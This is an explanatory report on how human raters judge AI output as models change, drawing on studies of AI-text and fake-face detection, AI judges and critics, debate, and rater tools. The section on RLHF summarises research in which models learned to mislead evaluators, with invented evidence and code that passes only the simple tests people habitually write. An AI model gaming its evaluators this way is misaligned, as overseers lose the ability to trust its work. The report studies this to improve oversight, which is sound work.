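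The update also shows that an AI judge calibrated on older models can pass far too much of newer models' work. The Center for AI Safety set the judge's threshold so that it passed about as much of four earlier models' work as people did, which was 3.3%. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, where people passed 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, where people passed 8.3%. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order. Human evaluators trained on the older agents might also become too generous, but this experiment didn't test that.

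### Ten instructions, sorted

The table below sorts ten instructions by how much they depend on the habits of particular models. It draws on the projects already described and four others. *TruthfulQA* (2021) tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) used paid workers to label AI-written sentences as true, false or neither. *EduGuardBench* (2025) tests models that act as teachers, and Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines* is a template for companies that need answers ranked.

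| Instruction | Source | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| In borderline cases, ask which output "would you rather receive from a customer assistant" | Ouyang and colleagues | Lasting |
| Keep evaluators "blinded to the model name" | *TruthfulQA* | Lasting |
| Label an answer harmful if it "ostensibly refuses but then provides the harmful content anyway" | *EduGuardBench* | Lasting |
| Judge as "a reasonable client commissioning the project" | Mazeika and colleagues | Lasting |
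| Rank by "helpfulness, accuracy, and harmlessness — in that order" | Mercor | Lasting |
| If a statement "sounds simply absurd it probably is", so mark it false | *Explore, Establish, Exploit* | Model-specific |
| Watch for "delve" and "tapestry" | WikiProject AI Cleanup | Model-specific |
| Watch for "unreadable or nonsensical text in images" | Mazeika and colleagues | Mixed |
| Spend at most 20 minutes comparing an agent's work with a professional's | Mazeika and colleagues | Mixed |
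| Look for repeated words and AI-style punctuation, but "Judge the overall pattern, not one clue" | Cox | Mixed |

"Lasting" here means only that an instruction doesn't depend on a model's habits. A lasting instruction may still be poor, or the employer may change it. Mercor's template puts helpfulness first, while the instructions that Ouyang and colleagues used for their final evaluation usually put truthfulness and harmlessness first. A rater can't follow both, though either order would make sense for a new model.

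Hiding the model's name partly protects against outdated beliefs, because a rater can't mark an answer down for a fault she associates with that model. The rule from *EduGuardBench* protects against a different mistake. Suppose a student asks for help cheating, and the model says it can't help, then gives the solution anyway. A rater who has learned that refusals open with "I cannot" might label this safe. The rule requires her to check whether the student got the solution.

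The advice about absurd statements makes sense only while a model's falsehoods sound absurd. The same instructions had workers mark a statement true if it was "a perfectly honest and reasonable thing to say", even if they weren't certain. This second rule is the more harmful of the two when a model writes plausible falsehoods, because following it means marking them true.

Garbled text in a client's logo is a fault whichever model made it, but evaluators should spend time looking for it only while models often produce it. The 20-minute limit also depends on current models, though less obviously. Mazeika and colleagues chose it after preliminary tests, and evaluators took 11.4 minutes on average, partly because so many mistakes were easy to see. The researchers expected evaluations to take longer as the agents improved.

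Cox's report on contractors who use AI to do their work has the clearest mixture of temporary and lasting advice. Reviewers learn to look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work, but they also learn from their guide not to rely on one clue. That last piece of advice is sound for any model, within limits. If three cues each have a likelihood ratio of 2 and appear independently, a reviewer can multiply the ratios to get 8, which raises a 20% suspicion to 67%. If the three always appear together, they count as one cue, and the suspicion rises only to 33%. WikiProject AI Cleanup notes that words typical of AI tend to appear together, so a reviewer who counts each one separately will be overconfident.

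A model update could also make a pattern out of date by removing the em dashes and the repeated words at once. Speed may last longer as a clue, since it comes from the contractor's wish to save time, but she can always wait before submitting. Reviewers also need confirmed cases to learn how reliable each clue is. One contractor told Cox that people often post a piece of work in the chat channel and ask whether it is AI-generated, and that the answer is usually yes. Unless someone then finds out how the contractor produced the work, people in the channel are only learning to share one another's suspicions.

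### A test for any instruction

We can sort most of these instructions by asking whether each would still be right if the model had no known faults. A new model will have faults, but for the first few weeks raters will have to judge it without anyone knowing what they are. Raters could still take the client's point of view or check whether an apparent refusal gives away the answer, but a list of words to watch for wouldn't help them.

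The test is less helpful with "check every citation". The instruction passes because opening the source works for any text, but its priority depends on the model. Naser tested two generations of OpenAI's small model. At the rates he found, a rater checking ten references would find four or five invented ones from the older model and about one from the newer. With the newer model, a rater who has five minutes might do better to check whether the two most important references support the claims. Chatbots that search the web now usually supply some citations, so WikiProject AI Cleanup lists unsourced text among its ineffective indicators of AI writing, while noting that the citations may be wrong.

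The test also misses unstated assumptions. The 20-minute limit passes because it mentions no fault, but it depends on how quickly people could spot the faults of 2025. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* defined a reasonably true sentence as one that "a typical adult would find" accurate. That definition mentions no fault either, but it works only while the claims are simple enough for a typical adult to judge. When an instruction contains a number or definition like these, it helps to ask what its writers had seen models do.

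An instruction that fails the test may still be worth teaching for a while. In the worked example, a one-second check of a reference's date raised the estimated chance that the answer was bad from 20% to 50%. WikiProject AI Cleanup keeps its historical indicators because they can still help editors find old, undetected machine-written text. It also groups the words that AI overuses by period, from 2023 to the present, so editors can see roughly which models each group fits. A rater who gets the same words in one undated list can't tell which ones still help identify AI text.

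## What happens to tell-tale signs when models change?

Raters usually know that a machine wrote the answer and have to judge whether it is any good. Most experiments on tell-tale signs instead test whether people can tell if a person or a machine made a text or picture. These experiments are still useful evidence of how the reliability of cues changes over time, because the researchers know the right answer for every item and AI systems have changed several times since the first experiments. But few of them taught people about one system and tested them on a later one, which is the situation a rater faces when a new model arrives.

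### Three short lessons on GPT-3

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked 780 paid online workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk to each read five passages from stories, news articles or recipes and judge whether a person or a machine had written each one. People who read text by GPT-2, a model from 2019, were right 57.9% of the time. Those who read text by its successor, GPT-3, were right 49.9% of the time, no better than chance. They were about as confident as the GPT-2 group, answering "definitely" roughly half the time.

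In a sample of 150 explanations, people who had read GPT-3's text commented on form, such as spelling and style, nearly twice as often as on meaning. "Usually AI has terrible grammer [sic] and messes up," one person wrote, but GPT-3 already wrote clean sentences. Nobody had taught these people to look for bad grammar, so new raters may also start with outdated ideas about the mistakes machines make.

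The researchers then gave 1,170 new people one of three short lessons. People given written advice to look for repetition and false facts, and to ignore grammar, spelling and style, were 52% accurate. Those given three practice passages, with the answer and an explanation after each, were 55% accurate. Those given three pairs of passages, and asked to pick the machine's from each pair, were 53% accurate. Only the practice passages made a statistically significant difference overall, and that difference was not significant for stories, news or recipes taken separately.

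Practice led people to pay more attention to meaning, and remarks about it rose from 25% to 50% of the total. The share of "definitely" answers also rose, from about 50% to 65%, but accuracy rose only five points. Telling raters to concentrate on content may therefore make them more confident without making them much more accurate, unless they also learn how to check whether the content is right.

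Neither group had any training, so the drop between GPT-2 and GPT-3 shows that the newer model was harder to spot, not that a learned skill had stopped working. The lessons used GPT-3 for both teaching and testing.

### Teaching people to find flaws in faces

Most of the later training experiments use pictures of faces, and many of the fake ones come from StyleGAN, a series of generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains one network to make images and another to tell them from real ones, until the second can no longer reliably tell the difference. Diffusion models, which many commercial image generators now use, instead start from random noise and remove it step by step.

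*Training humans for synthetic face image detection* (Rehman, Meier and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 184 people judged 32 faces, half of them real. Halfway through, 95 people had a lesson and the other 89 had a coffee break. The lesson taught people to examine the ears, eyes, lower face, forehead and hair in turn, then look for flaws such as mismatched earrings or glasses that merge into the skin. Afterwards, the trained group caught 79% of the fakes, compared with 58% for the untrained group, but recognised only 63% of the real faces, compared with 78%. Overall accuracy was 71.1% for the trained group and 68.3% for the untrained group, a difference that could be due to chance.

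The lesson worked in large part by making viewers more suspicious, which does little harm when half the faces are fake. Suppose both groups kept the same rates on 1,000 profile pictures of which 50 were fake. A trained viewer would catch about 40 of the fakes and an untrained viewer 29, but the trained viewer would also label 350 real people as fake, compared with 205 for the untrained viewer. The trained viewer would be right 64% of the time and the untrained viewer 77%. The lesson improves accuracy only if more than about 42% of the pictures are fake. It might still be worthwhile where missing a fake is much worse than a false alarm, but a safety reviewer looking for something that happens once in 10,000 outputs couldn't tolerate many false alarms for each real case found.

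The benefit also depended on the generator. After the lesson, the trained group's detection rate rose from 25% to 63% for StyleGAN2 faces and from 89% to 95% for faces from a diffusion model. The untrained group also caught 93% of the diffusion faces in the second half, so the lesson added little there. The comparison is rough because each person saw only four faces of each kind after the break. Rehman and colleagues expect their guidelines to need adapting for future generators.

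Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, tested a lesson of about five minutes on StyleGAN3 faces. The lesson covered flaws such as a single tooth in the middle of the mouth, followed by ten practice faces with feedback. The 664 participants included ordinary viewers and "super-recognisers", who are exceptionally good at remembering and matching faces. Each participant took either the trained or the untrained version.

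Ordinary viewers recruited online caught 31% of the fakes without the lesson, and a similar group caught 51% with it. But once Gray and colleagues accounted for false alarms, the trained viewers were only at chance, and the untrained ones were below it because they found the fake faces more convincing than the real ones. Super-recognisers went from chance to clearly above it, catching 41% without the lesson and 64% with it. When shown a real and a fake face side by side, ordinary viewers picked the fake 42% of the time without training and 48% with it.

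Teaching people to spot flaws works only if the flaws are there. Gray and colleagues describe two earlier experiments with passport photos that blend two people's faces. In Robertson and colleagues' experiment (2018), the photos had blurred hair and jawlines, and training people to notice the blurring helped. Kramer and colleagues (2019) removed those flaws and taught subtler signs, such as unusually smooth skin, but the training had no effect. Gray and colleagues expect the gains from their own lesson to shrink as generators leave fewer flaws.

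Flaws disappear unevenly, though. The review *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content* found that people generally struggle more as fakes become more realistic, but a newer kind of generator can be easier to spot than an older one. Lancaster University's *AI faces trusted more than faces of real people warn researchers* reports that people rated faces from a newer diffusion model as less realistic than those from an older GAN. In *Frontier vision—language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 1,667 adults saw only four practice images, then correctly judged 85% of a set of portraits that included some by ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. A course that tells people fakes are now perfect could therefore also mislead them.

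### Teaching overall impressions

In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) trained people without teaching them to look for flaws. People saw faces labelled human or AI and rated each for six qualities: distinctiveness, memorability, proportion, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness. The researchers did not tell them how to use these qualities to decide whether a face was AI-generated. The training takes about half an hour, according to Martlet's *New study contributed to by UVic Different Minds Lab successfully trains humans*.

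All 45 participants improved on faces they had not seen before, and average accuracy nearly doubled. Their confidence also began to match how often they were right. A separate group took the test twice without training, which ruled out practice as the explanation. An online replication at the University of Victoria in Canada also found a large improvement.

Accuracy can nearly double only if it starts low. The Martlet reports a 30 per cent improvement. If that means 30 percentage points, people probably went from about 35–40% to 65–70%. Someone who is right 35% of the time could reach 65% by giving the opposite answer every time, so part of the gain may come from reversing a mistaken belief. The Australian National University, where Dawel works, similarly says that AI faces tend to be more symmetrical, proportional and attractive, and that untrained people often take these qualities as signs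 of a real person.

Dawel and colleagues suggest that judging a face by its overall qualities may stay useful for longer than looking for flaws. Scientific American's *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science* explains that generators build new faces from patterns shared across millions of images, so their faces drift towards the average. That tendency is plausibly harder to remove with a software update than a flaw such as a third ear.

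But averageness also comes from how current generators work and how people use them. StyleGAN has a truncation setting that pulls faces towards the average, and a user can turn it down, though more faces then come out malformed. Someone using a text-prompted generator can ask for a crooked nose. Kim and colleagues used fakes that ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 made from photographs of real people, so some of the fakes probably kept those people's asymmetries. Averageness may last longer than a misshapen ear as a sign of AI, but it is still a model-specific cue.

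Nobody has yet shown that the lesson works on other generators. The university says it is effective for StyleGAN faces and that the team needs to find out whether it generalises. The team is also working on making the benefits last. The best evidence on retention comes from *Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces* (Seabrooke, Pattni and Highman, 2024), which reports four experiments on a different lesson with 661 people. Gray and colleagues report that that lesson's effect lasted at least 20 days. This shows that people can remember what they learned about StyleGAN2, but not that it helps them with later generators.

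### Analysts who improved without becoming more suspicious

Artefact training has had better results with professionals. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images*, gave 32 US government analysts a 30-minute lesson. It included 50 AI images and seven real ones, and covered impossible anatomy, odd textures, objects that couldn't work, wrong shadows and culturally implausible scenes. The analysts judged 40 images before the lesson and a different 40 after it, and half of them saw the two sets in the opposite order.

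The paper's estimates imply that analysts improved by about 5.5 percentage points, not the 9 it reports from a baseline of 72%. Half of the analysts went from 72% on set A to 73% on set B, and the other half went from 68% on set B to 78% on set A. The 5.5 points is the average of those two changes. The paper instead reports the difference between them, which mainly reflects set A being easier. The same averaging gives gains of about 8 points on AI images and 3 on real ones, so the improvement came more from spotting fakes. The paper attributes it mostly to recognising real photographs.

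The lesson probably did help. A separate analysis found that the analysts became clearly better at telling real images from fake ones, and unlike Rehman's participants, they did not get worse on real photographs. This may be because the lesson included real photographs with flaws caused by compression or poor focus, which taught them that a flaw doesn't prove an image is fake. It also warned them against relying on any single cue. No group took the lesson without these parts, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

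The analysts' comments also became more specific. Before the lesson they wrote things like "something looks off", and afterwards "chair seats don't levitate, usually". The second comment relies on knowledge of chairs, which won't go out of date but helps only while generators make that kind of mistake. Kamali and colleagues contrast their many examples with the text-only checklists that Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg tested in 2023, which produced no significant improvement. Kamali and colleagues tested the analysts straight after the lesson, using images from the same 2024 generators, including Midjourney and Stable Diffusion.

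### What frequent users knew that a list leaves out

The best test of how well people detect AI writing as models change involved no training. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired nine freelancers to judge whether a person or an AI had written each of a set of non-fiction articles. The four who rarely or never used language models for writing caught 57% of the AI articles and mistook about half of the human ones for AI, with high confidence. The five who often used them for writing caught 93% and mistook about 4% of the human articles for AI.

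Those five went on to judge four more batches, each with 30 human and 30 AI articles. The AI articles came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o with a round of paraphrasing, and o1-Pro, an OpenAI model released during the study. For the last batch, the researchers gave o1-Pro a guide to the clues the five experts used and told it to avoid them. The experts never got feedback. A majority vote of the five was wrong about only one of the 300 articles, but their individual results were less consistent.

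| AI articles written by | Caught by majority vote | Average for the five experts | Lowest individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 94% | 80% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 100% | 95% | 87% |
| o1-Pro | 97% | 79% | 17% |
| o1-Pro, avoiding the experts' clues | 100% | 74% | 0% |

One expert accounts for nearly all of the fall on o1-Pro. This person took contractions, slang and words like "just" and "actually" as signs of a human writer, and o1-Pro used them freely. On Claude, another expert caught 80% of the AI articles but also mistook 30% of the human ones for AI. That expert relied heavily on words that ChatGPT often uses and didn't know which ones Claude does. Both had learned cues that worked well on familiar models, and without feedback neither could tell that the cues had stopped working.

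The other experts seem to have had more clues to use when one failed. One noticed that AI articles often mentioned people called Emily or Sarah. At least one of those names appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's. o1-Pro tended to use the names of real people instead, yet this expert still caught 97% of its articles, so the names can't have been the only clue.

The five experts also knew what human writing looks like, which is necessary for estimating a cue's likelihood ratio. Non-experts treated any fancy word as a sign of AI, while the experts knew which words AI overused. When o1-Pro arrived, the experts commented more on what made an article sound human. They noticed, for example, that journalists repeat "says" where AI varies it with "notes" and "explains". How journalists write doesn't depend on the model, though their habits can change too.

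Russell and colleagues also gave the guide to two AI models and asked them to judge the articles. The best version caught 78% of the AI articles overall, against 71% for the same model without the guide or step-by-step reasoning. But it caught only 3% of the articles that o1-Pro, which also had the guide, wrote to avoid the clues. Four of the five people caught at least 87% of these. They evidently noticed things they hadn't written down, or weighed the clues better. No human beginner received the guide, so the experiment can't show how much of the failure came from the guide and how much from the models using it.

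This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from very few people. The researchers found one excellent judge and then recruited four others with similar backgrounds. They did not assign anyone to use ChatGPT, so the experts may already have been unusually observant readers. Still, the evidence suggests teaching raters to look for several kinds of clues and checking each rater separately when the model changes, because a majority vote can hide the fact that one rater's method has stopped working.

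### Which studies tested a later model?

| Study | What people learned from | What the test used | Tested on a later model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | GPT-3 text | GPT-3 text | No |
| Rehman and colleagues | Flaws in GAN and diffusion faces | StyleGAN2 and one diffusion model | No |
| Gray and colleagues | StyleGAN3 faces | StyleGAN3 faces | No |
| Dawel and colleagues | StyleGAN faces | New StyleGAN faces | No |
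| Kamali and colleagues | Images from 2024 diffusion models | Images from the same models | No |
| Russell and colleagues | Their own use of AI, mostly ChatGPT | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-Pro | Yes, o1-Pro |

The training studies mostly tested people on new images or passages, so they show that people learned more than the answers to particular examples. None shows how much the training still helps when the generator changes. Russell and colleagues tested a change of generator, but not the effect of training. An employer who wants to know whether a course will last would need a study that tests both.

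### When an AI assistant's mistakes move

Raters increasingly work alongside AI judges, whose mistakes also change. Kim and colleagues gave 19 AI models the same portraits that people had judged. In June 2026, the best models did about as well as adults in their twenties. A month later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8%, compared with 88.5% for that age group. A person checking portraits might therefore do best to rely on a model, if she knows when it is likely to be wrong.

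An update can make people's knowledge of a model's mistakes out of date. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, had people play a game set on an assembly line, in which an AI advised them whether objects were defective. Players learned which kinds of object the AI got wrong and stopped accepting its advice on those. The researchers then replaced the AI with a more accurate one. When the new AI made mistakes on objects the old one had got right, players kept trusting it on those objects, and the team could do worse than before.

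Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update preserves what users have learned:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

Suppose the old AI is right on 80 cases in 100, and a user knows which 20 to check herself. A new version is right on 85. If it fixes five old mistakes and adds none, compatibility is 100% and her habits still work. If it fixes 15 and adds ten, it is still right on only 70 of the original 80, so compatibility is 87.5%. She still checks only the old 20 cases, so she accepts ten wrong answers where she used to accept none, and the team's results fall by ten points even though the AI has improved by five.

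The portrait results show how this could happen with real models. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored only 58% overall and rarely labeled a portrait AI, but if half the portraits are AI-made, that label is right 92% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 89% and identified every AI portrait, but it also labeled 23% of the real photographs AI, so with the same mix its "AI" label is right only 81% of the time. Someone who had learned to accept that label from Llama without checking would be wrong more than twice as often when accepting it from Claude, the more accurate model overall.

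### Training against a changing bait

Companies that train staff to spot phishing (fraudulent email that tricks people into clicking a link or giving up a password) have a similar problem, because each new email can use a different story. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports an eight-month randomised experiment with more than 19,500 employees of a large US hospital system. The researchers sent ten rounds of simulated phishing emails, and some employees who clicked received a lesson on the spot.

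On average, the failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower for trained employees than for untrained ones. The choice of email made far more difference. Fewer than 2% of recipients fell for one about an Outlook password, while about 31% fell for one about a change to the holiday policy. Having recently completed the annual security course was not significantly related to clicking.

This could mean that lessons from one email don't help with the next, but in about three-quarters of cases, employees spent a minute or less on the lesson page. People who finished an interactive lesson were less likely to click later, though they may already have been more careful. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about whether lessons transfer than about training that interrupts people at work and gives them no reason to keep reading.

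## Can people be trained to judge work they could not have done?

A rater who knows no pharmacology can still check whether a paper cited in an answer about ibuprofen exists. She will find it much harder to tell whether the answer describes a drug interaction correctly, and better models make this harder still because they make fewer obvious mistakes. OpenAI warns that models may learn to produce work that looks good but contains errors people "systematically fail to notice".

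Subject knowledge helps raters most when they know things the model doesn't. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people who could question a language model answered hard questions better than people or the model alone. On factual questions, those who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right, which casts doubt on the idea that people were catching its mistakes by cross-examining it. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people did well by answering from their own knowledge when they had it and otherwise accepting the model's answer. That strategy stops helping once the model knows everything the person knows.

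### How RLHF made wrong answers more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people could judge two small models before and after RLHF. One model answered questions about long passages, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve puzzles.

The researchers hired 45 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, through the freelance site Upwork to judge the arguments. Each judged ten practice arguments, and the researchers dropped ten people for low accuracy, especially those who agreed with whatever the model argued. They hired 20 students with Python experience to judge the programs, gave them ten practice programs and kept ten of them. Those who remained had three minutes for each argument or ten minutes for each program, and earned more for correct verdicts.

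RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but people accepted many more of their wrong answers:

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, people's general preferences between chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Passages, people's verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People put at least as much effort into checking after RLHF, spending slightly longer on each program and writing slightly more tests. But the model's invented evidence had become more believable and its arguments more consistent. Before RLHF, it sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which made the mistake easy to spot. After RLHF, its programs also contained fewer of the mistakes students usually looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. One faulty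 program passed all four tests a student wrote for it, but only 26.8% of the full set.

Running a program is a good way to check it, but the students' tests were predictable. In a pilot, they had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. The researchers imitated this habit by rewarding the model for passing the two simplest tests. The experiment shows what can happen when training targets the checks that people habitually make, but not how often this happens in commercial models. When the researchers rewarded the models for being right instead, the models misled people far less. Raters might do better if they learned to vary their tests and include awkward inputs, but the experiment didn't try teaching this.

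The people judging passages didn't lack knowledge either. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which most adults could read in about 15 minutes. With enough time, the judges could have answered the questions themselves. We also can't learn much about training from the practice round, because everyone who stayed had taken it, and it removed weak judges as well as teaching the others.

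### Long, confident and agreeable answers

Wen and colleagues cite three 2023 studies, led by Tom Hosking, Mrinank Sharma and Samia Kabir, as evidence that people approve flawed answers that sound assertive, agree with the user or run long. In their own experiment, RLHF increased the share of a model's wrong arguments about passages that people marked as correct with complete confidence.

The effect of style on reward models is easier to measure. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested many of them on RM-Bench, which pairs a correct answer with a wrong one and varies which is longer and more elaborately formatted. One widely used type of model, with 27 billion parameters, chose correctly 92.4% of the time when the correct answer was the more elaborate one, but only 45.5% of the time, worse than chance, when the wrong answer was. The paper's best model, trained on more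 carefully selected preferences, scored 97.6% and 93.5% in the same two cases. Better training data can therefore nearly remove a reward model's bias towards elaborate answers. But these figures don't show how strong that bias is in any individual rater, partly because AI systems supplied many of the preferences.

Warning raters not to favor long answers may not help much, because the extra length is sometimes useful. An employer could find out which raters favor length even when it adds nothing by giving them two versions of an answer, one of them padded.

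### What training, guidelines and tools each add

Liu and colleagues also compared three ways of collecting human judgments. In the first, annotators saw only a conversation and two answers. Training on their choices raised a reward model's average score on several tests by 0.4 points, from 71.0 to 71.4. In the second, annotators also saw a description of the task, the qualities the user probably wanted and a guideline written for that item, and the score rose by 1.1 points. In the third, they followed a full protocol and could use search engines and AI assistants, and the score rose by 3.2 points.

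The same annotators worked on three comparable sets of data. Before the experiment, reward models trained on those sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.7-point advantage of the item guidelines could mostly reflect differences between the sets. The gain from the full protocol is much clearer. But the protocol combined tools with rules, so we can't tell how much the tools would have helped on their own. The rules required annotators to search when a task involved facts and to have an AI run any code, and did not let them leave the verdict to the AI. The scores also measure the reward model, so the annotators' own accuracy may have improved more or less than the scores did.

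That experiment did not test training, but Jain and colleagues have some evidence about practice. Their fact-checkers' unaided accuracy rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in a later one, when raters from the same pool had more practice. Some of the gain may have come from weaker raters dropping out, since the study did not follow a fixed group. Still, the result suggests that people can get substantially better at checking claims on subjects they don't know.

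Lessons in questioning a model have had less effect on accuracy. Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people a tutorial, which took a median of 18 minutes, before they used GPT-3.5 to answer questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The tutorial taught them to ask for specific facts first, ask about each possible answer separately, and request the model's reasoning. They answered 71% of the questions correctly, while the model was right 75% of the time when the researchers asked it directly. The study had no untrained group, so the tutorial may have helped, but people who took it were no more accurate than someone who accepted every answer would have been.

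*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) compared students who had taken a workshop on using AI with students who had not. After accepting a vague prompt, trained students asked follow-up questions in 59.2% of cases, compared with 27.9% for untrained students. Both groups judged answers more accurately when the prompt was specific, and this difference was larger among the trained students. That is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the trained students were more accurate overall. It seems easier to teach people to ask follow-up questions than to judge the answers.

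Another approach is to teach people where a model tends to fail. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which such lessons did not make people working with the model more accurate. The paper proposes testing instead whether people can predict when the model will be wrong. That is a fairer test of the lessons, though a model update could make them out of date.

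### Working with an AI critic

A critic is a model trained to find faults in another model's answers. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-4 to review ChatGPT's code. Contractors see the request, the program and a list of comments, each attached to a quote from the code. They can run the program, look things up, delete or rewrite comments, and add their own. Contractors often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded them or added new ones.

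To get test cases with known answers, McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to hide bugs in programs that ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug as if they had found it in a review, and checked that a critic model missed it at least once in three attempts. CriticGPT caught many more of the hidden bugs than a second group of contractors did without help, although those contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per program. The researchers think people caught fewer mainly because they made fewer comments. Some also didn't know the programming library involved, and some bugs were hard to find. A course could probably get people to write fuller reviews, but it couldn't teach them every library.

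In OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4*, CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with it caught about as many real bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, so their main contribution was to reject false alarms. A second contractor preferred these assisted reviews to an unassisted person's more than 60% of the time. Rejecting false alarms is useful, but a reviewer who only responds to the critic's comments is unlikely to find anything the critic missed. She might find more by reviewing the code herself before reading the comments.

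People also miss many of an AI judge's mistakes when they review its scores. In an experiment in *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the errors that researchers had planted and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of four-point errors but only 29% of two-point errors. They changed their own ratings 21% of the time after seeing a wrong AI rating and 17% of the time after a correct one. So the wrong ratings seldom swayed them, but they may also have learned little from the correct ones.

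### Judging a debate

In an AI debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a human judge picks one. Each debater is meant to expose the other's mistakes, so that the judge can decide by following the argument, without knowing the subject.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 507 people and questions about little-known developments in science and technology. About half started with a false belief, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Some participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. These participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Others questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong statement half the time. Their accuracy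 went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

Debate's large apparent advantage is uncertain. The percentages imply groups of only 92 and 80 people, so the nine-point difference between their final scores could be due to chance. The debate group also started ten points lower, and people who only abandoned a false belief and then guessed would have risen to 50% on average. The result is more convincing when Carro and colleagues add the people who read a debate before a group discussion, which brings accuracy to 61.3%. Combining the judgments of small groups by vote gave 62.5%, or 65.3% when more confident people's votes counted for more, but letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy.

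According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), debate did better than a single adviser in several earlier experiments, but the adviser in those experiments was wrong half the time. A rater usually works with a model that she knows is right much more often. Recchia and colleagues therefore used a model that was right on three questions out of four. In their first experiment, half of the people read the model's arguments for both answers before talking to it. These people did better than the others when the model was wrong. Over all the questions, they scored 73% and the others scored 69%, but neither group beat the model's 75%.

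Debate may also help less as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four methods of supervising a stronger AI system. Debate worked best, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

### When to show the AI's verdict

Searching the web can make a rater more confident in a wrong answer. In their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to judge 48 difficult questions each. The freelancers estimated the probability of each answer, read GPT-4's answer, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. On average, the research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This was also true of those who earned an extra $15 for each correct verdict. They may have gained confidence whenever they confirmed a detail of the answer, without finding the part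 that was wrong.

Half of the participants also received research questions written by GPT-4, such as what a particular Lojban word means. These didn't help. The two groups scored 73% and 74%, about the same as someone who trusted GPT-4 every time. Experts thought only about 40% of the research questions were likely to help a non-expert. Another ten people did their own research without seeing GPT-4's answers. They also averaged 73%, but two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone who had seen the answers. Ten people are too few to show that working without the AI's answer is better, but their results suggest that choosing good researchers may matter as much as choosing good tools.

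Jain and colleagues tested which parts of an AI assistant's work to show raters, using the sentences where the AI was least confident. Raters who saw its reasoning and verdicts did much better than unaided raters if the AI was right and worse if it was wrong. Showing only search results and quotations from sources worked better: raters' accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI had reached the right verdict, and didn't fall when it had reached the wrong one. Seeing the AI argue for both verdicts made no clear difference.

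The best display changed as raters gained experience. In the later round, the quotations no longer helped, and seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate than working alone. An employer who tests an assistant on new raters therefore needs to test it again once they have practised. A better display can also make reviewers more confident without improving their judgment, as *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found when people reviewed the work of AI agents.

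### Habits that a course could teach

These experiments suggest several habits that don't depend on a particular model. Most of the evidence for these habits comes from measuring people or changing their tools. Very little comes from teaching a habit to one group and comparing that group with another.

| Habit | Evidence so far | Tested as training? |
|---|---|---|
| Split a claim into parts that can be checked | AI-written research questions gave no benefit (Recchia and colleagues) | No |
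| Check independent sources | Quotations helped new raters, and raters improved with practice (Jain and colleagues) | Practice only, with no comparison group |
| Judge before seeing the AI's view | A quick first estimate did not prevent overconfidence (Recchia and colleagues) | No |
| State confidence | Confident judgments were right more often (Carro and colleagues) | No |
| Say "I cannot tell" | Raters had the option but little reason to use it | No |
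| Ask the model follow-up questions | Trained students did so more often (*Teaching Students to Question the Machine*) | Yes, with uncertain effects on accuracy |

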